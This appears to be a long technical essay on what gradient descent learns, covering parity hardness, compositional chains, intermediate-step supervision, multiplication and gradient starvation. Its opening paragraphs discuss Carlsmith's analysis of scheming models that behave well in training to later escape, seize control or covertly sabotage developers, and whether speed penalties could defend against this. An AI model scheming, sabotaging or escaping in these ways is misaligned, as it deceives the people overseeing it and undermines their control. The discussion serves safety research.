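Carlsmith discusses penalties of this kind as a possible defence against scheming, in which a model behaves well during training to gain power later. Developers could put models under time pressure, limit their computing resources, or make them plan in writing that people can read. He warns that such measures must not make models much less competitive, and that some come close to using less capable models.

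The defence relies on the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. Carlsmith thinks the decision to behave well in training is plausibly easy to reach. The schemer must also check whether the time has come to escape or seize control, which is harder if people are monitoring it closely and setting traps. Sabotaging its developers' work in the meantime without getting caught would take planning and be the most demanding part, but a schemer could choose not to do it.

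Carlsmith's estimate of about 0.1% of a model's computation covers only the decision to behave well. He compares it with the saving from a simpler goal, which he estimates at no more than 0.0001% of the model's parameters. The comparison assumes that no step spent on scheming can also help earn reward. He acknowledges that this may not hold if a model can do the extra reasoning in parallel with useful work.

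Whether models have spare depth also matters. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B were in use, refining probabilities. But Csordás and colleagues point out that this precision matters less in practice, where only the few most likely tokens count. If later training rewards only the final answer, some of that depth might become available for other reasoning with little loss in performance.

This argument is about reward, and it is less clear whether training would also select for speed as an extra criterion. The closest thing to a general penalty in ordinary training is weight decay, which penalizes the size of the weights. Carlsmith reports Hubinger's view that the two frames are equivalent, because one can compare rewards with the biases held fixed or compare biases with the loss held fixed. Carlsmith is not convinced. He imagines a buyer who searches hard for the cheapest house but also has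 some poorly understood tastes, and says he would predict the purchase from the price.

In either frame, a 0.1% difference matters only if training optimises hard enough to be sensitive to it. Carlsmith thinks the size of a model's scratchpad, or when developers stop training, could easily matter more.

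## Why does gradient descent fail on parity when small networks can compute it?

The shortcuts that trained networks learned in the earlier experiments were both shallow and possible to find, so those experiments cannot separate runtime cost from learnability. Parity can. A small network with one hidden layer can compute the parity of a long string, but gradient descent usually fails to find the weights if the only label is the final answer. (Liu and colleagues' transformers did learn parity on 100-symbol strings, but their training labels gave the running parity after every symbol.)

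### Why partial guesses earn nothing

The mathematics is simpler if we write a 0 bit as +1 and a 1 bit as −1. The parity of a set S of bits is then their product, p_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} x_i, which is +1 when S contains an even number of 1 bits and −1 when it contains an odd number.

Suppose three bits matter and a network has identified two of them. On uniformly random strings, the third bit flips the answer half the time, so whatever the network computes from the other two will be right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. A network that has identified 99 of 100 relevant bits does no better. In general, any function that ignores even one bit of S has zero correlation with p_S. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that a learner that tests a wrong set of bits gets no indication of which bits in it were right.

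Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, describe gradient descent as measuring how well slightly different versions of a network correlate with the target, then moving towards the ones that correlate better. If none of these versions correlates with the target, training makes little or no progress.

The zero correlation depends on the inputs being uniform. If each bit were 0 with probability 3/4, the parity computed without one relevant bit would match the true parity 75% of the time, so partial solutions would do better than chance. Researchers have proved that networks can learn parity efficiently under several non-uniform input distributions.

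### The statistical query argument

Theorists usually explain the failure with an argument about statistical queries. A statistical query learner chooses a function φ(x, y) of an input and its label, and receives the average of φ over the data, accurate to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual examples. Gradient descent on the whole data distribution roughly fits this description, because each entry of the gradient is an average of this kind. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that any statistical query learner needs exponentially many queries to learn some parity function.

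The proof relies on the number of possible targets, which is 2^d for strings of d bits because each set S of bit positions has its own parity p_S. Since the label y is +1 or −1, any query can be written as a part that does not depend on the label plus a part y·g(x). The average of the second part is the correlation between g and p_S. The parities are orthogonal, so if g stays between −1 and 1, its squared correlations with all of them sum to at most 1. Therefore, at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation of size τ or more with g.

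For 100 bits and a tolerance of one in a million, that is 10¹² parities out of about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Zero is an acceptable answer to the query for all the others. An answer of zero therefore rules out at most 10¹² candidates, so a learner would need roughly 10¹⁸ queries to check them all.

*Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out two weaknesses in this explanation. The proof lets an adversary choose the small error in each answer, whereas real gradient descent gets either the exact average or a random estimate that is correct on average. The proof also shows only that each learner fails on some parity, which may differ between learners. In practice, gradient descent also fails on the parity of the whole string, where there is no unknown set to search for. Earlier work proved that particular parities are hard by using the large number of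 sets of the same size, but that argument doesn't cover the parity of the whole string because only one set contains every bit.

### Why a small network still fails

Shoshani and Shamir proved a hardness result for every fixed parity above a minimum size, including that of the whole string. They studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network can compute p_S with |S| + 1 hidden units, because the answer depends only on c, the number of ones in S. For three bits, the following formula works, where [z]₊ is the larger of z and 0:

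p_S = 1 − 2[c]₊ + 4[c − 1]₊ − 4[c − 2]₊

As c goes from 0 to 3, the formula gives 1, −1, 1 and −1. Three units create the zigzag and a fourth supplies the constant. This is the counting shortcut again, with modest weights.

Shoshani and Shamir studied perturbed gradient descent, which adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights at every step. The loss was minus the correlation between the network's output and the parity, so a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 0 and a perfect one has a loss of −1. They proved that after T steps the loss is almost certainly still within exp(−|S|/18) of 0, unless T or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|. The noise can be very small, as long as it is not exponentially small.

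The proof starts from the gradient. For a hidden unit with input weights w, bias b and output weight u, the slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ is

−u · E[p_S(x) · xᵢ · 1(w·x + b > 0)]

The last factor is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise. It is a linear threshold function, which works like a weighted vote of the bits. Multiplying p_S by xᵢ gives another parity, which drops bit i if S contained it and adds it otherwise. Each slope is therefore proportional to the correlation between a weighted vote and a parity. That correlation is called a Fourier coefficient of the vote.

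When all the bits have equal weight, the coefficient can be fairly large, on the order of 1/√|S| for the parity of a whole string. In that case, the vote and the parity both depend only on the number of ones. For random weights, however, Shoshani and Shamir proved that the square of the coefficient is on average less than 6·exp(−|S|/4), which is below 10⁻¹⁰ for 100 relevant bits.

Some weight settings therefore do have a useful gradient, but they take up a tiny part of the weight space. To show that training is unlikely to reach them, the proof compares the real run with an imaginary one that treats every gradient shorter than exp(−|S|/18) as zero. The noise makes the two runs almost indistinguishable. The imaginary run is a random walk unless it reaches a region with larger gradients, which is very unlikely within T steps. Weights produced by a random walk have almost no correlation with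 the parity.

The theorem has very loose constants. It requires |S| to be at least 72·ln(5ndσ²(T + 1)), where n is the number of hidden units, d is the length of the string and T is the number of steps. With 1,000 units, strings of 3,000 bits, σ = 1 and a million steps, |S| has to be at least about 2,200.

Training fails in practice on much smaller parities. Abbe and Sandon made images from a grid of 169 squares, each black or white at random, and labelled each one by whether its number of black squares was even or odd. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units learned its 1,000 training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. It saw the same images many times, so it could lower its loss by memorising them. The theorem instead concerns the average loss over all possible strings, where memorising a small sample does not help.

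The theorem also covers only a narrow kind of training. For the more common squared loss, Shoshani and Shamir proved a similar result only for a network with a single ReLU unit. Their proof does not apply to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method, which estimates each gradient from a few random examples. They conjecture that parity is hard for SGD too, across a very broad class of networks.

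*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, September 2026) describes the same difficulty geometrically. The paper studies tree tensor networks, simplified models that combine their inputs along the branches of a tree and can compute parity exactly. It proves that a local minimum in these models, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse, is also a global minimum if the weights are as small as possible for the function they compute. Training therefore can't get stuck at such a minimum with a loss higher than the model's best.

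In tree tensor networks, the obstacle to learning parity is instead an extremely flat saddle point around a half-learned solution. There is a path out, but for n bits, a step of length ε lowers the loss by at most about ε^(n/2). With 100 bits and a step of 0.1, that is about 10⁻⁵⁰. Furman and colleagues suspect that other hard targets create similar saddle points, but they have not proved it. Tree tensor networks are also simpler than the networks people use.

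### Sparse parity and hidden progress

Gradient descent can learn parity when only a few bits matter. In the sparse parity problem, the label is the parity of k bits out of n, and the learner has to find which k. With 50 bits, there are 19,600 possible sets of three and about 10.3 billion sets of ten.

A learner needs very few examples to identify the right set of bits. Each labelled example rules out about half of the remaining wrong sets, so with 50 input bits, roughly 15 examples are enough to identify a set of three and 34 to identify a set of ten, plus a few more to be safe. The difficulty is computational, because the number of statistical queries a learner needs to find k bits among n grows as n^k. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a conjecture that ordinary fully connected networks need on the order of n^(k−1) training steps. Ignoring constant factors,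 that is 2,500 steps for three of 50 bits and about 2 × 10¹⁵ for ten.

Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small networks to compute the parity of two, three or four bits in strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits. In their main experiments, every combination of architecture, loss, initialization and batch size had some learning rate at which at least a fifth of runs reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. Transformers were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16 examples.

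Training took longer when more bits were relevant. In a separate experiment, four-layer networks solved every case with up to six relevant bits within 50,000 steps, but for seven bits the researchers report only that training finished within 500,000. On short strings, training time grew roughly as a power of the string length n, with an exponent that rose with the number of relevant bits k. On longer strings, it grew faster than that.

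For most of a typical run, accuracy stayed near 50%, and then it rose abruptly. This looks like random search, as if the network tried one set of bits after another until it found the right one. But several findings count against that explanation:

- A random search sometimes gets lucky early, but none of a million runs did.
- Runs from the same starting weights took similar amounts of time even when they saw different examples.
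- If each hidden unit were making separate guesses, a network with ten times as many units should finish about ten times faster. In fact, training time stopped improving once networks were fairly wide.

The gradient shows which bits are relevant. In a single ReLU unit whose weights all start at 1, the slope for a relevant bit depends on the correlation between a majority vote and a parity of k − 1 bits. For an irrelevant bit, the parity has k + 1 bits and the correlation is smaller. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap.

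With 51 input bits, two of them relevant, the slopes are about 0.056 for the relevant bits and 0.001 for the others. With four relevant bits, they fall to about 0.001 and 0.00007. The gap still distinguishes the relevant bits, but detecting it takes far more data. Measuring a slope of size s takes on the order of 1/s² random examples, or roughly 300 in the two-bit case and 800,000 in the four-bit case.

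During training, the weights on relevant bits therefore drift steadily while the others fluctuate. The loss does not visibly improve until the relevant weights are larger than the rest, which is why the paper's title calls this progress "hidden".

An idealised network that multiplies k weighted sums together shows why the final improvement is so sudden. Each relevant weight v grows at a rate of v^(k−1). For k = 3 and a starting value of 1, this gives v = 1/(1 − t), so v reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99. If each sum also includes 10,000 irrelevant bits, v has to reach about 100 to stand out from them, so accuracy barely improves for about the first 99% of the run.

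The proofs cover fewer cases than the experiments. Barak and colleagues' proof for ordinary two-layer networks requires special starting weights and batches whose size grows as n^k, although small batches also worked in practice. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (October 2026) builds on the Fourier gap and studies how much useful gradient information a network's features provide during training.

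### Learners that succeed

An algorithm that combines individual examples exactly can learn parity easily. Go back to writing bits as 0 and 1, and let sᵢ be 1 if bit i is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Each example then gives a linear equation in the sᵢ, with sums taken as odd or even. Suppose the examples are:

- 110, with parity 1, so s₁ + s₂ is odd.
- 011, with parity 1, so s₂ + s₃ is odd.
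- 111, with parity 0, so s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even.

The first and last equations imply that s₃ = 1. Then s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1, so the hidden set contains bits 1 and 3. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, finds the hidden set among n bits in about n³ operations, from slightly more than n examples. On Abbe and Sandon's 169-square images, it would have needed fewer than 200 of the 1,000 training examples.

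Gaussian elimination fails if some labels are wrong, because a single false equation can spoil the solution. Barak and colleagues' networks learned a parity of three bits out of 50 even when 49% of the training labels were flipped. This is strong evidence that the networks were not carrying out a hidden form of elimination.

However, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* that SGD on a specially built network can learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parity. They chose the architecture and starting weights so that training simulates the algorithm step by step. The starting weights do not depend on which parity is the target, but they are very different from the random weights that developers normally use.

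The construction relies on processing one example at a time, because each update can then record an individual equation. Averaging over a large batch destroys that information. Abbe and Sandon showed that, with noisy gradients, the error rate is at least

1/2 − (J/σ)·(1/m + C)^(1/4)

Here m is the batch size, σ is the noise level, and J is the total size of the gradients the same run would accumulate on randomly labelled data. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets, which is about 10⁻¹⁰ for parities of 10 out of 50 bits. With very large batches, the last factor falls to about 0.003, and it shrinks further as the parity gets larger. The error then stays close to 50% unless J/σ is very large. With a batch size of one, the last factor is at least 1 and the bound no longer rules out learning.

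Some forms of gradient-based training can therefore learn parity. The failure depends on uniformly random inputs, a label for only the final answer, and an ordinary network with ordinary starting weights.

### Fast to run but hard to find

For 100 bits, the counting network needs only 101 hidden units and fewer than 20 sequential steps, but gradient descent does not find it. A solution that takes little computation to run is therefore not necessarily learnable.

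This does not rule out a speed preference, because a preference among solutions that fit the data has no effect if training never finds a solution. These networks were also too shallow to keep a running bit, so their failure does not show what training would do if it could reach both a fast solution and a slow one.

The statistical query bound depends on the number of possible targets and how weakly they correlate, not on how a network computes them, so it applies equally to deep and shallow networks. With only a final label to learn from, a network faces the same difficulty whether it would compute parity by counting the ones, merging neighbouring instructions or updating a running bit. The failure on parity is therefore not evidence that sequential algorithms are hard to find in general.

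Gradient descent easily learns to add up 100 bits, even though keeping a running total also takes 100 steps, so the length of the sequential procedure doesn't explain why parity is hard either. Each bit contributes to the sum independently, so a network improves with every bit it includes, whereas in parity an incomplete set of bits carries no information about the answer.

Most practical tasks probably give gradient descent a stronger signal than parity does. Abbe and Sandon (2018) give the example of recognising outdoor scenes, where the label correlates with whether the top-left pixel is sky blue. A randomly initialised network is likely to compute something that correlates with that pixel's colour, which gives gradient descent a starting point. A sequential task can offer similar clues. In the walker task, the last move alone gives partial information about where the walker ends up, though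 the exact answer also depends on earlier moves.

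## Why are long chains of steps hard to learn from the final answer alone?

A network can learn from the walker's last move even if the training data label only the final position. Many other chains of steps offer no such starting point. If a mistake at any step scrambles the final answer, a network that has learned most of the chain scores no better than one that has learned none of it.

### The search problem

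Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, study this difficulty with a task called k-fold composition. A number between 1 and N goes through k rounds. In round i, a hidden permutation πᵢ replaces the number with another, and then a visible permutation σᵢ replaces it again. The hidden permutations are the same in every example. The input lists the visible ones, which change each time. The answer is

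f(σ, x) = σ_k(π_k(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …))

The network has to work out all k hidden permutations from examples that show only the starting number x, the visible permutations and the final number.

With N = 5, each hidden permutation has 120 possibilities, so four rounds allow about 207 million combinations and 16 rounds allow about 1.8 × 10³³. Nearly all of them have the same loss. Even a network that has 15 of the 16 hidden permutations right and has picked the other at random gives the right answer one time in five on average, the same as guessing.

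Being partly right in every round barely improves accuracy either. If a network's version of each hidden permutation is correct for two of the five numbers, each round keeps only a quarter of the advantage over guessing, so accuracy after k rounds is 1/5 + (4/5)·(1/4)^k. This is 40% with one round and 20.3% with four. With 16 rounds, accuracy is only about two parts in ten billion above the 20% expected from guessing.

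Wang and colleagues prove a lower bound for statistical query learners, which see only averages over the data. For some constant c, such a learner needs either N^(ck) queries or averages accurate to within N^(−ck). Estimating averages that accurately would take a number of examples exponential in k. Yet roughly N·k examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, contain enough information to identify the hidden permutations, so the main obstacle is computation rather than data, as with sparse parity.

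Long chains are hard to learn even though a transformer can express them. With log₂ k + 1 layers, it can compute the answer for k rounds by merging neighbouring rounds, so five layers are enough for 16 rounds. The lower bound applies to the whole class of functions, which contains one function for each choice of hidden permutations. It rules out an efficient learner that works for every choice, but a learner whose design happened to suit a particular choice could still learn that one easily.

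### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) obtained a bound for a single fixed task in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*. They started from the cycle task, whose input lists the connections in a graph with 2n vertices and names two of them. The network has to output whether a path joins the named pair. In half the examples, all the vertices form one ring, with the pair on opposite sides. In the other half, they form two rings of n vertices, with one of the pair in each.

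A sequential algorithm can start at one named vertex and follow the ring for n steps, ending either at the other named vertex or back at the start. Checking fewer than n connections cannot distinguish the two cases, because any n − 1 connections have the same distribution in both.

The paper generalises this observation into a measure called the globality degree. It is the smallest number of input tokens that carry usable information about the answer, given a count of how often each token appears in the input. Information is usable if it shrinks no faster than an inverse power of the input's length. The cycle task has a globality degree of at least n. The parity of k bits out of n has a globality degree of k when k is at most n/2.

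Abbe and colleagues conjecture that an ordinary transformer can efficiently learn to beat guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. They proved the "only if" half for a variant of the cycle task in which the graph is either one ring of 3n vertices or three rings of n. On this task, a transformer of polynomial size, trained for a polynomial number of steps on gradients averaged over all the data, never does noticeably better than chance. The proof relies on random starting weights and random position markers that favour no part of the input, so a network whose design directed it to the relevant tokens might still be able to learn the task.

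In experiments on the original task, the amount of training that GPT-2-style models with 10 to 85 million parameters needed rose steeply as n grew. The smallest model failed at n = 7 within 100,000 training steps, each with 512 new examples. Merging stretches of path takes only three rounds when n = 7, so a shortage of layers probably doesn't explain the failure.

The researchers proved a similar result for transformers that can write intermediate tokens before answering but get no labels for those tokens during training. With a long enough scratchpad, a transformer can follow the ring one vertex at a time. Gradient descent still does not find this sequential algorithm, so extra room for serial computation is not enough by itself to make the algorithm learnable.

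A network can sometimes learn a long chain without an exponential search. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026), a transformer learned to combine a long chain of memorised connections on a path-finding task without labels for the steps, which the researchers had expected to take exponential time. Its internal representations of the vertices had come to reflect distances across the whole graph, which reduced the chain to nearly a single step. The number of possible chains therefore makes learning hard only if the network has no other way to find the answer.

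### Labels for intermediate steps

Let yᵢ be the parity of the first i bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Then y₁ = x₁, and every later value is yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁·xᵢ. If the training data include the parity of every prefix instead of only y₁₀₀, the first label depends on one bit, the next on two, and so on. A network that can use the previous parity needs to combine only two values at each position. Abbe and colleagues show that writing out these intermediate results lowers the globality degree from k to 2 when the target is the parity of the first k bits of a string of at least 2k bits.

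Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 100-symbol parity strings with a label for every prefix. In the main experiments, the networks did not receive earlier labels as input, so the labels provided more training signal without adding computation at runtime. Each string contained parity problems of every length from 1 to 100, forming a progression from easy to hard. Even the sparser labels in their later experiment would have included some short prefixes.

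Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that intermediate labels can make parity learnable. They studied a recurrent network that reads d bits and must output the parity of an unknown half of them. The labels give the parity of neighbouring pairs of relevant bits, then of pairs of pairs, and so on up a tree. With 64 relevant bits, the tree contains 63 parities, including the final answer.

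During training, the network receives the correct earlier results as input, a method called teacher forcing, but at test time it has to use its own. Wies and colleagues show that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates at each step, so if each of the 63 results is wrong in 0.1% of cases, the final answer is wrong in at most 6.3%. They prove that the network learns the task with a number of examples and updates polynomial in d.

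They extend the result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided the training data include labels for enough intermediate steps. Without those labels, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn some classes of these functions, under standard assumptions from cryptography or complexity theory. This limit concerns the hardest functions in a class, and it does not apply to parity, which Gaussian elimination can learn.

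Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, found an even sharper contrast in a one-layer transformer. Their network also computes parity by combining bits in pairs up a tree. The average of two bits is 0 if they differ and either +1 or −1 if they match, and a fixed feedforward function turns this average into the pair's parity. The network only has to learn which two earlier positions to attend to at each step. Each step's label correlates with the product of only one pair of inputs, so the gradient identifies that pair, and with teacher forcing a single update is enough to learn the positions.

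Kim and Suzuki prove that no polynomial number of gradient measurements is enough to learn the task from the final label alone. The bound applies when the relevant bits are chosen at random and an adversary can add exponentially small errors to the measurements.

### When written steps also add computation

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, point out that written steps supervise the model during training and give it working space when it answers a question. An experiment that adds written steps for both purposes changes learnability, serial depth and runtime cost at once.

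With eight relevant bits, Kim and Suzuki's transformer has to produce seven results in sequence at test time, which a network that answers immediately does not do. This difference matters less for the recurrent network of Wies and colleagues, which already updates its memory once per input bit and so could keep a running parity of the relevant bits without outputting intermediate results. Its difficulty learning from final labels is therefore better evidence that gradient descent can fail to find a sequential algorithm that the architecture allows.

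The extra computation matters more when a fixed-depth transformer can't compute the answer directly, which is probably true of long sequences of five-object shuffles. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track these shuffles if the training data labels the written steps. The steps help by providing both better supervision and greater expressivity, and the result doesn't show how much each contributes.

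Writing out the steps also made the cycle task easy. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers to list the vertices on the path from one named vertex, and these models learned the task at sizes where models without a scratchpad had failed. But models trained on paths of six steps failed on paths of twelve, even though the graphs had the same number of vertices. The researchers fixed this by hiding every earlier state except the latest. A recency bias had similarly helped Liu and colleagues' transformers follow the sequential algorithm. With a similar scratchpad, models trained on parity strings of up to 30 bits worked on strings of 50 to 55 bits.

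Searching a graph is harder than following a ring because some branches are dead ends. Depth-first search moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise backtracks to try another branch. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that a two-layer transformer can learn this procedure and then apply it to unfamiliar graphs.

The proof requires training examples that show each move of a depth-first search, including the backtracking, and that are balanced so that no vertex label has a special role. The model is therefore supervised on every step of a sequential algorithm that runs across written tokens. The paper also shows that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before each move, which is nine steps for six layers. This result is about what the transformer can represent, and the proof about training covers only the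 two-layer case.

### Easy examples before hard ones

Changing only the training data gives cleaner evidence about learnability. Wang and colleagues did this for k-fold composition by training a transformer on chains of 1, 2, 4, 8 and finally 16 rounds. The first layer learns the hidden permutations from the one-round examples. Each later layer only has to learn how to join two results from the previous layer, so no stage requires a search through whole chains.

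They prove that about k⁴N⁶ examples are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the chain length k multiplies this number by 16, whereas if N^k examples were needed, doubling k would square the number. The order of the examples doesn't matter much. If the data mix chains of all these lengths, a layer receives almost no gradient until the previous layer works, because its inputs contain no useful signal before then. The layers therefore learn one after another even when the examples aren't sorted by chain length.

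The proofs use simplified transformers with some weights set in advance to suit the solution, but the researchers also trained a standard transformer on chains of four rounds. It failed when all its training examples had four rounds and succeeded when they were a mixture of one, two and four. The architecture was the same in both runs, so only learnability can explain the difference.

The solution in the proofs is parallel, and its serial depth grows with the logarithm of k. A network given only the final answers to long chains cannot efficiently find even this shallow solution. The curriculum experiments therefore do not show that sequential algorithms are harder to learn than parallel ones. The five-layer network in the main experiment had too few layers to process 16 rounds at one round per layer, so the experiment could not have shown whether training favors sequential or parallel algorithms.

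### Multiplication

Multiplication is a similar test on a more familiar problem. In Deng and colleagues' method, implicit chain of thought, the model learns from written steps but eventually has to answer without writing them. Training starts with complete solutions, such as 12 × 34 = 48 + 360 = 408. The researchers then delete the intermediate tokens a few at a time as training continues, until the model has to write 408 immediately after the question.

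Bai, Pres and colleagues used this method in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) to train small GPT-style transformers from scratch on 80,800 products of two four-digit numbers. They compared it with standard training on the same questions and answers without any intermediate steps.

| Layers and attention heads | Training | Products entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 4 heads | Answers only | About 1% |
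| 12 layers, 8 heads | Answers only | About 1% |
| 2 layers, 4 heads | Written steps, gradually removed | 100% |
| 2 layers, 4 heads | Answers plus a running sum | 99% |

The standard two-layer model got about 81% of individual digits right, and its accuracy was the same after 60 passes through the data as after 13. It got only about 1% of its training products entirely right, so training had not led to the faster of two solutions that fit the data, because the model did not fit the data at all well.

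To see what the model missed, number the digits of the two factors from the right as a₀, a₁, … and b₀, b₁, …. The running sum at position k is

ĉ_k = Σ_{i+j=k} aᵢbⱼ + r_{k−1}

where r_{k−1} is the carry from the previous position. The answer's digit is the last digit of ĉ_k, and the rest becomes the next carry. For 12 × 34, the running sums are 8, then 6 + 4 = 10, then 3 + 1 = 4, which give the digits 8, 0 and 4 from right to left.

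In a four-digit multiplication problem, the fourth digit of the answer from the right depends on four products of digits, plus a carry that depends on six more. With standard training, the network quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. It never learned the four digits in between. Their loss stopped falling even though they were the only digits still producing gradients. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network had settled in a local optimum, without the connections between distant digits that the middle digits require.

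The model trained with disappearing steps did have those connections. At each position, attention heads in its first layer picked out a pair of digits and stored information about their product. Heads in the second layer then collected the products needed for each answer digit. The worked solutions listed their steps in order, but the model trained on them computed the products with a shallow tree.

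In the last experiment in the table, the researchers used no written steps. They added small linear readouts to two attention heads and trained them to predict the running sum ĉ_k alongside the usual answer. The readouts aren't needed after training, so the finished model does the same computation per answer as one trained the standard way. Expressivity and runtime cost therefore can't explain why its accuracy rose from about 1% to 99%.

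The running sum is a hint designed for this one task, and standard training does not always fail so badly. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model reached 95%. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes their emphasis on distant digits and attributes the difficulty to writing numbers as a one-dimensional string. If the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a model with 321 parameters is enough. This changes both the input and the architecture, so it doesn't contradict the finding that better supervision can make the original transformer succeed. It does suggest that the length of the calculation is not what makes it hard.

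### Learning from rewards for the final answer

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to write useful steps without labels for any of them, but only with suitable data. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a task with two separate chains of n vertices. The input gives the links in both chains and a starting vertex. A one-layer transformer writes one vertex after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward only if it finishes on the chain that contains the starting vertex.

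Training uses policy gradient, which makes outputs more likely if they led to a reward. If enough examples start near the end of a chain, the model learns in polynomial time to follow the links one by one. It can then handle longer chains than those in its training data. If such examples become too rare, the model's behaviour barely changes even after exponentially long training.

This is probably because an untrained model moves between vertices almost at random. From the second-to-last vertex, a single forward step earns the reward, so training reinforces that step. From a distant vertex, the model is likely to cross between the chains many times before it stops. It then finishes on the correct chain about half the time, whatever its first step was, so the reward gives little information about which steps were useful. Abbe and colleagues' negative result for unlabelled scratchpads fits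 this explanation, because their rings included no short routes.

Ran-Milo and colleagues also report that easy examples matter when they train Qwen language models on maths problems. In their theoretical task, the model has the same architecture and working space whether or not the data includes short examples. It could implement the sequential algorithm in both cases, and the data determined whether the model learned it in training.

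Their result is also relevant to whether training favors faster solutions. The reward has no penalty for length, and the researchers show that a model could earn almost the full reward by moving back and forth along the correct chain before reaching its end. Policy gradient instead learns the direct route. They describe this as an implicit bias towards efficient reasoning.

Accuracy during training may explain this bias. A partly trained model occasionally crosses to the wrong chain, and every extra step adds another opportunity for this error. With a 2% chance of crossing at each step, a ten-step route stays on the correct chain 82% of the time, but a 100-step route only 13% of the time. The direct route would therefore earn more reward while the model is learning. In Carlsmith's terms, its speed would be a contributor to reward, and training would favor the route even without a separate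 preference for fast computation.

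## Which solutions does training find first?

A network trained by gradient descent learns some parts of a task before others, and what it learns first affects what it learns next. An early rule can help the network learn a harder one, as happened when Wang and colleagues mixed short chains with long ones. But an early rule can also remove the errors that would have taught the network the harder rule.

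Errors matter because examples that a network already gets right contribute little to the gradient. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−m)). The margin m measures how strongly the network favours the right class, and it is negative when the network is wrong. The slope of this loss has magnitude 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the network favours neither class (m = 0) and about 0.007 when m = 5. If an easily learned feature of the input gives a margin of 5 on most examples, the gradient those examples provide for learning anything else falls to about 1/75 of its original size.

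### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for the way a common feature can slow the learning of a rarer one. The paper shows this in a simplified setting where one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some of them.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gives a formal definition. Let sᵢ be the strength of feature i in the training data, and let zⱼ* be the network's response to feature j at the end of training. Feature i starves feature j if

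dzⱼ*/d(sᵢ²) < 0

Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to j. The paper proves that if two features overlap slightly in the training examples, the stronger one starves the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, cross-entropy loss with weight decay, and a very wide network whose output is approximately a linear function of its weights. Its "features" are the main directions in the network's gradients, which may not be properties a person would name.

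In one experiment, the researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. It learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network relied almost entirely on the horizontal coordinate. Training for longer, changing the architecture and using standard regularisers such as weight decay did not restore the curved boundary, but penalising the squared size of the network's outputs did, because it stopped the feature learned first from producing very large margins.

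The loss of gradient explains the result better than a preference for speed does. The straight boundary, which the network learned early, is simpler than the curved one and takes little computation, since a network could compute it without a hidden layer. But the new penalty changed which boundary the network learned without reducing the computation the curved one needs.

### Three bits, learned together or one at a time

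Early features can also make later ones easier to learn. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, proved that gradient-based training can efficiently learn some complicated functions if they also contain simpler parts that lead up to the complicated ones. Their proof used sparsely connected layers and an unusual training method. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, moved to ordinary two-layer networks and compared two targets. Both depend on the same three bits, hidden among d random bits with values of +1 or −1:

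- h₁ = x₁x₂x₃
- h₂ = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

The first target is the parity of the three bits. The second, h₂, is the sum of the running parity after each bit, so a single label combines the intermediate results with the final answer.

To see why this helps, consider a hidden unit with small weights. The training signal for weight wᵢ is proportional to E[y·xᵢ·σ′(w·x)], where y is the target and σ′ is the slope of the unit's activation function. When the target is h₂, the network can learn the bits in order:

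1. The average of h₂·x₁ is 1, so w₁ starts growing immediately. The averages of h₂·x₂ and h₂·x₃ are both 0.
2. Once w₁ is large, σ′ varies with x₁. The signal for w₂ now includes the average of h₂·x₁x₂, which is also 1, multiplied by w₁.
3. Once w₁ and w₂ are both large, σ′ also varies with x₁x₂, and w₃ receives a signal in the same way.

The average squared error falls from 3 to 2, then to 1 and finally to 0, as the network fits each term.

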